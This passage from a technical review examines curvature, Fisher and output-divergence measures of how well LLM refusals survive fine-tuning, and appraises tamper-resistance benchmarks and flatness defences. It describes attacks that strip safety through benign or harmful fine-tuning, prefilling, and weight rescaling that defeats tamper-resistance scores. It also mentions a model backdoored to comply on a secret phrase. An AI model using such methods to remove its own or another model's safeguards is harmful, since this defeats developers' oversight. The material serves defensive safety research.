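where $R$ is a random projection down to 4,096 dimensions. They build $F_R$ from the projected gradients of 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Without the projection, this would be the invariant $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ for one matrix.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

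| Further training | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (summaries of dialogues) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
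| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was much lower for the benign datasets than for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers. It didn't clearly separate the specially chosen Alpaca examples from the benign data, although on LLaMA those examples did about as much damage as the bad medical advice. A warning would be most useful for this kind of dataset, because nothing in it looks harmful. The maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.42, not far below the score for bad medical advice, so a measure that groups them with harmless data misses most of the damage.

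Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, and link the failure to how it represents weight changes. But the exact quadratic form is computed on the merged weights, so it doesn't depend on how the LoRA factors are written. They also suggest that LoRA strengthens curvature coupling, but the score uses the complete weight change, which already includes any bend in the path. The failure could also come from weight changes too large for a second-order approximation, or from errors in the estimate itself.

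Random projection introduces one such error. For a gradient $g$ and a weight change $\Delta w$, a random projection that preserves lengths on average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((Rg)\cdot(R\,\Delta w))^2\big]\approx(g\cdot\Delta w)^2+\frac{\|g\|^2\,\|\Delta w\|^2}{4096}.$$

Only the first term on the right is invariant to rescaling. The second term is larger than the first whenever the cosine between $g$ and $\Delta w$ is below about $1/64$. At a cosine of 0.005, it is about ten times as large, so the score mostly measures how far the weights moved. Averaging over many layers reduces the random scatter but not the bias from the second term.

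Treating each matrix separately causes another error. In the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, raising $w_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $w_2$ by 0.1 has no first-order effect on the output, so the full quadratic form is 0. Treating each weight as its own block gives a total of 0.02. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives 0.04 in the full form but still 0.02 block by block.

The Overlap Score is also less of a forecast than Springer and colleagues suggest. It can be computed without harmful test prompts, but it requires the fine-tuned model's weights. A developer would have to fine-tune the model first, and could then test directly whether it still refuses.

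### Sharpness before and after benign fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues looked for the part of the network where benign fine-tuning damages refusals. They estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each of the seven main weight matrices in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did this once for safety, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and once for comparison, using 100 questions from the science quiz dataset SciQ paired with correct answers.

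| Measurement | Refusals | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest eigenvalue, all layers | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Share of the five largest, all layers | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| Share of the largest eigenvalue, second-to-last layer | 71.8% | 22.3% |
| Estimated rank | 8 | 11 |
| Growth in the top eigenvalue of the last down-projection after 100 Alpaca examples | 11.2 times | 1.2 times |

The shares are out of the top 64 eigenvalues of each matrix. The last row compares two different models, one with extra training on refusals and the other on SciQ.

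They conclude that refusals depend on a narrow path late in the network, which connects recognizing a harmful request to choosing a response, and that benign fine-tuning makes this path fragile.

The growth figures are less sensitive to scale than the shares. Multiplying a whole weight matrix by $c$ divides all its Fisher eigenvalues by $c^2$, both before and after fine-tuning, so the growth factor of 11.2 stays the same, although scaling individual neurons can still change it. The shares combine eigenvalues from several matrices, so even scaling a whole matrix can change them.

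A bigger problem is that the responses are fixed refusals, not the model's own, so this is an empirical Fisher matrix rather than the true one. Suppose a single weight $w$ controls the probability $p$ of a refusal through the logistic function $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The true Fisher value is $p(1-p)$, but the empirical value computed from a fixed refusal is $(1-p)^2$.

| Probability of refusal | True Fisher | Fisher with a fixed refusal |
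|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Raising the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the fixed-refusal value a hundredfold but the true value only ninefold. So the roughly hundredfold flattening that Guo and colleagues found after safety training may have occurred partly because the model had learned to produce those refusals. Their 100 prompts came from the same dataset as the safety training, which makes this more likely.

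The 11.2-fold increase has the same ambiguity. As a model stops refusing, the fixed-refusal value rises, even if the true Fisher value falls. The increase could therefore be a result of lost safety rather than a sign of its cause. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the top eigenvalues in the middle layers kept falling while those in the last layers rose.

The choice of responses may also exaggerate how concentrated safety is. Refusals resemble one another more than quiz answers do, so their gradients probably share a large component, which produces one large eigenvalue. The true Fisher matrix has no such component, since the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own responses. Also, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights it covers. Springer and colleagues also used 100 examples, so the sample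 size guarantees some of the low rank in both studies.

The case for a late refusal path also rests on experiments that don't use the Fisher matrix. Guo and colleagues copied internal signals from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying, but this is nearly guaranteed because only the last normalization and the output matrix come after that point. The effect also grew with depth and was largest at the final layer, which is more informative. Separately, starting the fine-tuned model's responses with an apology reduced its attack success rate (ASR) from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights, which suggests the model could still recognize harmful requests.

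*SafeAnchor* (2026) uses an empirical Fisher matrix to defend models that are fine-tuned on one domain after another. It computes the matrix over the LoRA weights, keeps enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the total, and treats their span as the safety subspace. The paper acknowledges that this matrix is a biased approximation. The subspace also depends on how the two LoRA factors divide the weight change between them, so two copies of the same model could get different protection.

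### Restoring safety with curvature

Bach and colleagues use curvature to repair a model after fine-tuning. They don't estimate a Fisher matrix, but the ideal version of their method has the same kind of invariance. It looks for the weight change that most increases the loss on harmful data for a fixed cost to the model's ordinary task:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\;\nabla L_{\mathrm{harm}}^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta\theta^\top H_{\mathrm{task}}\,\Delta\theta\le\delta^2.$$

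The solution points along $H_{\mathrm{task}}^{-1}\nabla L_{\mathrm{harm}}$. If $H_{\mathrm{task}}$ is invertible, it takes equivalent weights to equivalent models, as an undamped Newton step does.

The method worked well on three models that had lost some of their safety during LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of 382 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

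| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

Llama-3.1's loss on the Dolly task rose only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3. Restoration protected less well against a stronger attack, in which Bach and colleagues forced the model to begin a compliant answer. Under this attack, the restored Llama-3.1 model still gave harmful responses 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before restoration and 47.4% for the original model.

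It's unclear how much curvature contributes to these results. The method estimates $H_{\mathrm{task}}$ from about ten pairs of vectors, each consisting of a small step and the resulting change in the gradient. It scales both vectors to length 1 before storing a pair, which discards most of the information about the curvature along each direction. Steps along directions of curvature 100 and 0.01 would both imply a curvature of 1. This scaling also depends on the coordinates, so the practical method loses the invariance of the ideal one. A comparison with a simpler gradient method shows the two optimization paths but not how many harmful answers remained after each method.

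The method is based on the idea that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content mostly intact. Bach and colleagues compared the curvature patterns of Llama-3 8B before and after fine-tuning and found a difference of 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. With LoRA, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%, respectively. They measured the patterns along gradient-based directions, so rescaling could change all four numbers.

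Bach and colleagues' other evidence is invariant under reparameterization because it uses only the losses on individual prompts. In the published version of their paper, the losses before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.85 to 0.99 on harmful prompts, for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and at −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of data.

However, a high correlation doesn't mean that a model still refuses harmful requests. Llama-2 7B had a correlation of 0.992 under LoRA, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 21.4%. The harmful dataset consists of instructions, so the losses may mostly measure how well a model predicts the wording of the requests.

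### The trap in dividing the Hessian by the Fisher matrix

Using $F$ as the metric in $G^{-1}H$ seems a natural way to get an invariant sharpness score. The result is $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}H)$, the trace of the loss's Hessian after correction by the Fisher matrix. For a log loss, though, the two matrices are nearly the same thing:

$$H=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad F=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

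$H$ and $F$ differ only in whether the responses come from the data or the model. If the model's probabilities match the data, then $H=F$, and the trace of $F^{-1}H$ is the number of weights. If $F$ has no inverse and we use the pseudo-inverse, the trace is the rank of $F$. In the two-weight example, the trace is 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. The score is invariant but contains no information about how easily the model breaks. Dong and Cheng's metric has the same problem under a squared-error loss.

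*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes this score and proves that the exact version is invariant. The experiments use an approximation based only on the diagonal entries of the two matrices. They test it on image classifiers, including a three-layer ReLU network that recognizes handwritten digits.

In a ReLU network, each output score is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the diagonal entries of $H$ and $F$ are equal when computed on the same inputs, even if the network doesn't fit the data perfectly. The exact diagonal version should therefore equal the number of weights that affect the output, which is at most about 270,000 for this network, but the measured scores don't resemble such a count.

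| Batch size | Reported score | Hessian trace | Score divided by trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 485 | 98.5% |
| 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 499 | 98.1% |
| 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 499 | 97.7% |

In every row, the score is about 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace, probably because of the damping constant that Ahmed and colleagues add to each Fisher entry. If that constant were about 0.002 and much larger than the entries, the score would be roughly the Hessian trace divided by 0.002. This explanation isn't certain, because they give a far smaller constant, 0.000001, for a related calculation. But if it's right, the link between their score and test accuracy is evidence about the ordinary trace, not the Fisher correction.

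In the two-weight network with a damping constant of 1, the trace of $(F+I)^{-1}H$ is 0.67 at $(1,1)$ and 0.99 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so the score is no longer invariant. Weak damping gives a count of dimensions, but as the constant grows, the score becomes proportional to the raw Hessian trace, which the correction was supposed to replace.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant, but attribute this to how they estimate the Fisher matrix. For the layer rescaling they tested, that can't be the main reason. Multiplying a layer by $\alpha$ divides the diagonal entries of both matrices by $\alpha^2$, so without damping the ratio of those entries would stay the same, apart from sampling error.

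Their theoretical bound on generalization doesn't help either. They say it shows that flatter solutions generalize better, but sharpness is in the denominator, so a sharper solution gets a smaller bound.

### Comparing safety with general behaviour

A more informative score would compare two Fisher matrices from different prompts. Let $F_s$ be the matrix for safety prompts and $F_g$ the one for a broad sample of ordinary prompts, both with responses drawn from the model. For a given weight change, define

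$$\mu(\Delta\theta)=\frac{\Delta\theta^\top F_s\,\Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^\top F_g\,\Delta\theta}.$$

To second order, this ratio is the KL divergence on safety prompts divided by the KL divergence on ordinary ones. Rescaling changes neither divergence, so it preserves the ratio. Let $F_s$ and $F_g$ be the Fisher matrices on safety and ordinary prompts. If $F_g$ is invertible, the ratio's largest value over all directions is the top eigenvalue of $F_g^{-1}F_s$. A high value means that an attacker could change the model's refusals a lot while barely changing its ordinary answers, and so keep the model useful. The ratio is only a suggestion, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of it on a safety-trained language model.

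For example, let a model's output have mean $p=w_1w_2$ on safety prompts. On half of the ordinary prompts the mean is $q=w_3w_4$, and on the other half it is $0.2p$. All outputs have variance 1. Then

$$\mu=\frac{(\Delta p)^2}{0.5\,(\Delta q)^2+0.02\,(\Delta p)^2},$$

which has a maximum of 50, when $q$ stays fixed. If the second half of the ordinary prompts depended on $p$ itself instead of $0.2p$, the maximum would be only 2, because nobody could change the refusals without also changing many ordinary answers. Both values stay the same if we rescale $(w_1,w_2)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$, whereas the top eigenvalue of $F_s$ rises from 2 to 100.01.

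The main obstacle is that $F_g$ would be singular in practice. With billions of weights and a limited sample of ordinary prompts, moving the weights in some directions will change refusals without changing any of the sampled answers, so the maximum will be infinite. Damping would avoid this but would make the result depend on scale again.

It is easier to compute the ratio only for the weight changes that real fine-tuning runs produce. This doesn't require a full matrix, because

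$$\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta=\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\Delta\theta)^2\big].$$

An evaluator can sample responses, measure how fast each one's log-probability changes in the direction of $\Delta\theta$, and average the squares of those rates. This avoids damping, random projection and separate blocks for each matrix. But the result is a second-order approximation, so it could be wrong for a large update.

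*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* also measures curvature along actual training steps. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then trained it again on the kind of data it had originally learned from. They split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term. The curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning data had included less of the original kind of data. For a given step, rescaling the weights and the step together changes neither term.

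## Measuring outputs instead of weights

An evaluator can avoid the rescaling problem by comparing a model's outputs, rather than its weights, with those of another model. This shows how much training has changed the model's refusals, but not how easily further training would remove them. Finding that out requires fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing and measuring how much training that takes.

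### Comparing two models token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. For prompts $x$ and response texts $y$, the divergence between two models at position $k$ is

$$D_k=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the text before that position. If the first model wrote the responses, the values of $D_k$ add up to the KL divergence between the models' whole responses.

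$D_k$ depends on the weights only through the two models' probabilities, so function-preserving symmetries, changes of coordinates and extra layers like SpecDef's leave it unchanged, apart from rounding errors. For small weight changes, the Fisher matrix gives $D_k$ to second order. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar distance, the behavioral loss, as the average squared difference between two networks' outputs, and suggests KL divergence for language models. Two networks can have the same average training loss while making different mistakes, but their behavioral loss is zero only if their outputs match on every input in the dataset.

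Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used per-token divergence to find where safety training changes a model. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and compared the safety-trained and raw versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B along those answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the raw model would. They also made raw Llama 2 begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", which cut its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

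### A refusal that depends on one token

Suppose a model's first token decides its whole response. "I" begins a refusal and "Sure" begins a harmful answer, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If fine-tuning changes the probability of refusal to $q$, the divergence of the original from the new model is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{q}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{1-q}.$$

| New probability of refusal | KL divergence | ASR, most likely token | ASR, one random sample | Chance of a harmful answer in ten samples |
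|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.036 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 (no change) | 0 | 0% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 0% | 10% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.856 | 100% | 60% | over 99.9% |

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the decoding settings, the rules for choosing a token from the probabilities. An evaluator who always takes the most likely token would find nothing wrong with the model at 0.9, although someone who asked it ten times would probably get a harmful answer. KL divergence detects the change earlier, but it doesn't show whether the model became more or less safe. The model in the top row is safer than the original and still has a positive divergence.

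KL divergence also counts harmless changes of wording. If the original model began 98% of its responses with "I", 1% with "Sorry" and 1% with "Sure", swapping the first two probabilities would give a divergence of 4.4. That is five times the value in the bottom row, even though the model would refuse as often as before.

### Choices that affect the result

Evaluators also have to choose a reference model, and the choice can reverse what a high divergence means. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with its base version and treats high divergence throughout the response to safety prompts as a sign of deep alignment. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it started from, where low divergence over the first tokens is associated with greater safety.

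The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the bottom row of the table, reversing the two models raises it from 0.86 to 2.09. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the two directions, using 500 responses to harmful prompts, half of them adversarial. Averaging over token positions can hide a change. A divergence of 2 at each of the first three tokens and zero at the next 297 averages 0.02 per token.

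No set of prompts covers every input, so a model that complies with harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase can match a safe model on every test prompt. KL divergence can be computed without a judge, but one is needed to determine whether outputs are harmful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored altered models with StrongREJECT, which rates how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Increases in that score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests.

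### Sharper networks with better outputs

If flatness were a good sign of reliable behaviour, flatter networks would also have better outputs by other measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this on two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG19, and a vision transformer. They used three image datasets and six training recipes: plain training, weight decay and data augmentation, each with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights. Each recipe started from the same ten sets of random weights.

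They measured sharpness in three ways, including relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which don't change when whole layers are rescaled. They also measured calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy), accuracy on corrupted images, and consistency, measured as the share of test images on which networks trained from different random starts disagree. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

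| Training | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35 | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 28.2% |
| Weight decay | 60 | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 28.1% |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 16.8% |
| Weight decay and SAM | 89 | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 12.1% |
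| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 6.9% |

The flattest networks were the worst on almost every metric, but in some other experiments the flatter network was more accurate. On the larger TinyImageNet collection, SAM made ResNet-18 slightly flatter on average and raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, a very strong version of SAM made the network far sharper than plain training did and lowered its accuracy to 62.9%.

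The plain networks classified every training image correctly, so growing confidence alone could have lowered their sharpness. Overconfidence also causes poor calibration, so it may partly explain why these networks had both low sharpness and bad calibration.

Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness instead reflects how complex a function the network has learned. In a simpler experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, then repeated it with the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the networks became sharper as the gap narrowed. Something similar could happen with refusals. Answering a question about killing a computer process while refusing one about killing a person takes a more complex function than refusing everything. A developer who selected for flatness might therefore end up with a model that refuses everything.

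That is speculation, because none of these experiments tested refusals. The only language model in the study was a four-layer network that sorted people's names by country. Mason-Williams and colleagues think their findings would probably extend to large language models, but leave testing that to future work. Their results are good evidence against treating flatness as a general sign of quality, but they don't show that sharper chat models are safer.

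### Same outputs, different durability

The main weakness of output measures is that two models can give identical outputs but respond very differently to fine-tuning. SpecDef showed this by adding layers to a model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later showed it without changing the architecture. They multiplied every attention head's queries by $\alpha$ and divided its keys by $\alpha$, which leaves the outputs the same.

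They used two models from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether removing hazardous biology from the training data makes a model harder to misuse. Each model has 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They then trained both on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, using plain SGD at a single learning rate.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Median steps to 60% training accuracy | Final accuracy on new questions |
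|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

The two unfiltered copies gave the same answers before training, yet one took nearly twice as many steps as the other. This difference is large and consistent, since the fast copy took at most 125 steps and the slow copy at least 225. The small differences in the table mean little, with only three runs per row and 100 new questions.

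I think Rosati and colleagues go too far in concluding that the filtered model's apparent resistance is just an artefact of how its weights are scaled. They never tried $\alpha=8$ on the unfiltered model, which might have learned faster still, so their comparison doesn't rule out a real benefit from filtering.

They also tested a small BERT model after training it to forget how to recognize two categories of news. Rescaling its queries and keys cut the time to relearn the categories from 280 steps to 25, even when the rescaled and unrescaled models each used the best of three learning rates. This was a single pair of runs, and both models did best at the highest rate, so a wider search might change the gap.

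An output distance has the same value for both BERT copies. Any minimum number of steps it guarantees under this attack must therefore hold for the faster copy too, so that minimum can't exceed 25. The same limit applies to the exact local learning coefficient and any other score that this rescaling doesn't change.

Differences in models' current outputs can be just as misleading. Hossain and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.64 out of 1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct before any tampering, compared with 0.31 for its base version. After the most effective attack on each model, every model with 7 to 8 billion weights and without an added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

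### Fine-tuning cost

The remedy is to measure outputs after fine-tuning as well as before. Choose a harm level $h$ and a list $\mathcal{A}$ of training procedures, and let $\theta_t^A$ be the weights after $t$ steps of procedure $A$. The fine-tuning cost is

$$C_h(\theta)=\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ \min\Big\{t:\ \mathrm{harm}(\theta_t^A)\ge h\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{ability}(\theta_t^A)\ge 0.9\,\mathrm{ability}(\theta)\Big\}.$$

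A higher $C_h$ means a more durable model. The second condition excludes runs that wreck the model, and 0.9 is one possible threshold. Rescaling the weights can change $C_h$, and should do so if the rescaling makes the listed procedures faster or slower. If the list allows an attacker to apply any rescaling first, weights that are equivalent under rescaling have the same $C_h$.

For example, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If we ignore the ability condition, this procedure reaches a harm level of 50% in three or four steps and 80% in five or six. The full curve is more informative than the endpoint alone.

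The learning rate can change the answer. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues attached a small output head to the language model Pythia-160M. They put a fixed matrix, multiplied by $s$, in front of the part they trained. All versions had identical outputs before training.

| Scale $s$ | Median steps to 70% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
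| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | more than 500 |

Dividing the learning rate by $s^2$ exactly reproduces the run with $s=1$, so the slow versions offer no protection against someone who tries higher rates. The effect also occurs with published defences. In Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef experiments, one protected Llama model hadn't relearned hazardous biology after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, but relearned it in 40 steps at 0.000005.

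Steps are a poor unit for comparing studies, because a step on 64 examples takes about sixteen times as much computation as a step on four examples of the same length. *Deep Ignorance* lists other obstacles to comparison, including differences in models, data and text length. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which is about repeated attempts to jailbreak a model, recommends counting arithmetic operations because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model of 6.9 billion weights on 1,172 questions of 200 tokens each would take about $10^{16}$ operations. Evaluators should also state whether the total includes failed attempts, since an attacker who needs 40 tries has to run all of them.

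### Current protocols

Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench, the broadest of the recent protocols, covers 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering, including harmless and harmful fine-tuning and direct changes to internal signals. For each pair of model and tampering method, an automatic search tries 40 settings. The result is the highest StrongREJECT score among the altered models that keep at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

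Without the ability condition, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning produced a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request and still be little help to an attacker.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. This is strong evidence that current safeguards don't last, but it leaves little room to rank the models. Under a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.39 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.56. TamperBench measures the highest harmfulness score an attack reaches within a search budget. It would be more useful for ranking if it also measured how much effort attacks need to reach several fixed scores.

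The SpecDef protocol counts the steps until a model reaches the target score or breaks down. It treats a breakdown as a success for the defence, whereas TamperBench discards the broken model and keeps searching for a working one. The two protocols could therefore give different ratings to a defence that makes some training runs fail.

Developers don't seem to do much of this testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents tools for testing open models with their safeguards removed, found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models were evaluating these risks comprehensively.

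### Cost and coverage

Fine-tuning tests take far more work than the other measures.

| Measure | Work for one model | What it tests directly |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | About 4,800 responses, no training | Random damage to the weights |
| Per-token divergence | Two models each process 330 answers, no training | Present behaviour on those prompts |
| SpecDef protocol | 15 training runs per task (five learning rates, three seeds) | Steps needed to reach a target |
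| TamperBench | 360 trials (nine attacks, 40 settings each) | Greatest harm found while the model still works |

The extra work tests durability directly, but only against the attacks on the list. An easier attack may exist, so the measured effort is an upper limit on what an attacker would need. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers could confirm only several hundred.

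Trying many learning rates doesn't fully cover rescaling either. Each run in an ordinary search uses one rate for all the weights, but rescaling queries against keys acts like giving them different rates. Testers could cover this case by running the search on a few rescaled copies of each model.

Weight-based scores still take so little compute that they can be calculated many times during training, when hundreds of fine-tuning runs would be impractical. To test whether they are useful for this, researchers could compute them for the TamperBench models and compare the ranking with the number of steps needed to break each model. The published harmfulness scores wouldn't be enough, because most are too close together.

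## Whether training for flatness makes safety harder to remove

A flatness score means more if changing a model's flatness also changes how well its safety survives fine-tuning. The evidence for VISAGE can't show whether this happens, because it comes from comparing two existing models that differ in many other ways. Several research groups have instead trained or edited models to make them flatter. Most of these models keep more of their safety after fine-tuning, but it isn't clear that flatness is the reason.

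### Flattening the loss on harmful data

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, designed a defence for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. Some of that data may be harmful, but the company controls the training. During safety training, Antibody adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi),$$

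where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The penalty is the most that a step of length $\rho$ could lower this loss, which is roughly the progress an attacker could make in one step.

Nguyen and colleagues call this sharpness, but for small steps it mostly measures slope. A safety-trained model isn't at a minimum of the harmful-data loss, so the gradient $g$ of that loss isn't zero. They approximate the minimum by taking one step along $-g$. If $H$ is the Hessian of the harmful-data loss and $\hat g=g/\|g\|$, this gives

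$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}\approx\rho\,\|g\|-\tfrac12\rho^2\,\hat g^\top H\hat g.$$

Training against the penalty therefore shortens the gradient, and the second term favours more upward curvature along it. The gradient's length also depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-weight network, the gradient is about seven times as long at $(10,\,0.1)$ as at $(1,1)$.

During safety training, Antibody also teaches the model to keep refusing after a small step towards harmful behaviour. During fine-tuning, it gives less weight to examples whose answers the model assigns a low probability compared with a stock refusal.

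In the default test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest GSM8K maths problems. They added the parts of the defence one at a time and measured the share of 699 malicious prompts that the model answered harmfully.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the flatness penalty | 13.0% | 16.0% |
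| With reweighted examples as well | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With refusal training after a harmful step (full Antibody) | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The flatness penalty accounts for nearly half of the total reduction, although this share could change if the parts were added in a different order. The penalty also had its intended effect on the gradients. At the start of fine-tuning, harmful examples produced shorter gradients after training with the penalty than after ordinary safety training, and shorter gradients than benign examples did.

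This is the best evidence that flattening of some kind helps. However, the penalty uses almost 5,000 compliant answers to harmful requests, which ordinary safety training doesn't use, so some of the benefit could come from this extra data. A comparison that used the same answers without the flatness penalty would help separate the two effects.

An earlier defence called Booster also penalises the progress of a harmful step, but it keeps the penalty's strength constant, whereas Antibody adjusts it during training. Booster does not change the fine-tuning stage, so its results help show what a flatness penalty can do without Antibody's other parts. The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on four tasks, again with a fifth of the data harmful.

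| Customer's task | Ordinary safety training | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 36.3% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Sorting news | 34.6% | 15.9% | 1.2% |
| Maths problems | 23.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 36.9% | 24.2% |

On the last task, which used 100 passes through the data instead of 20, Booster's benefit almost disappeared. In separate tests, its share of harmful answers also rose quickly with the learning rate. Antibody's share stayed low at higher learning rates than Booster's, but began to rise significantly at 0.0001, ten times the default. The flatness penalty therefore seems to delay the loss of safety more than prevent it.

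### Flattening the safety loss

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flatten the loss used in safety training itself. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who developed AsFT.) Their method, ShaPO, is a form of SAM that perturbs only a chosen set $\mathcal{S}$ of weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon_{\mathcal S}\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\epsilon_{\mathcal S}).$$

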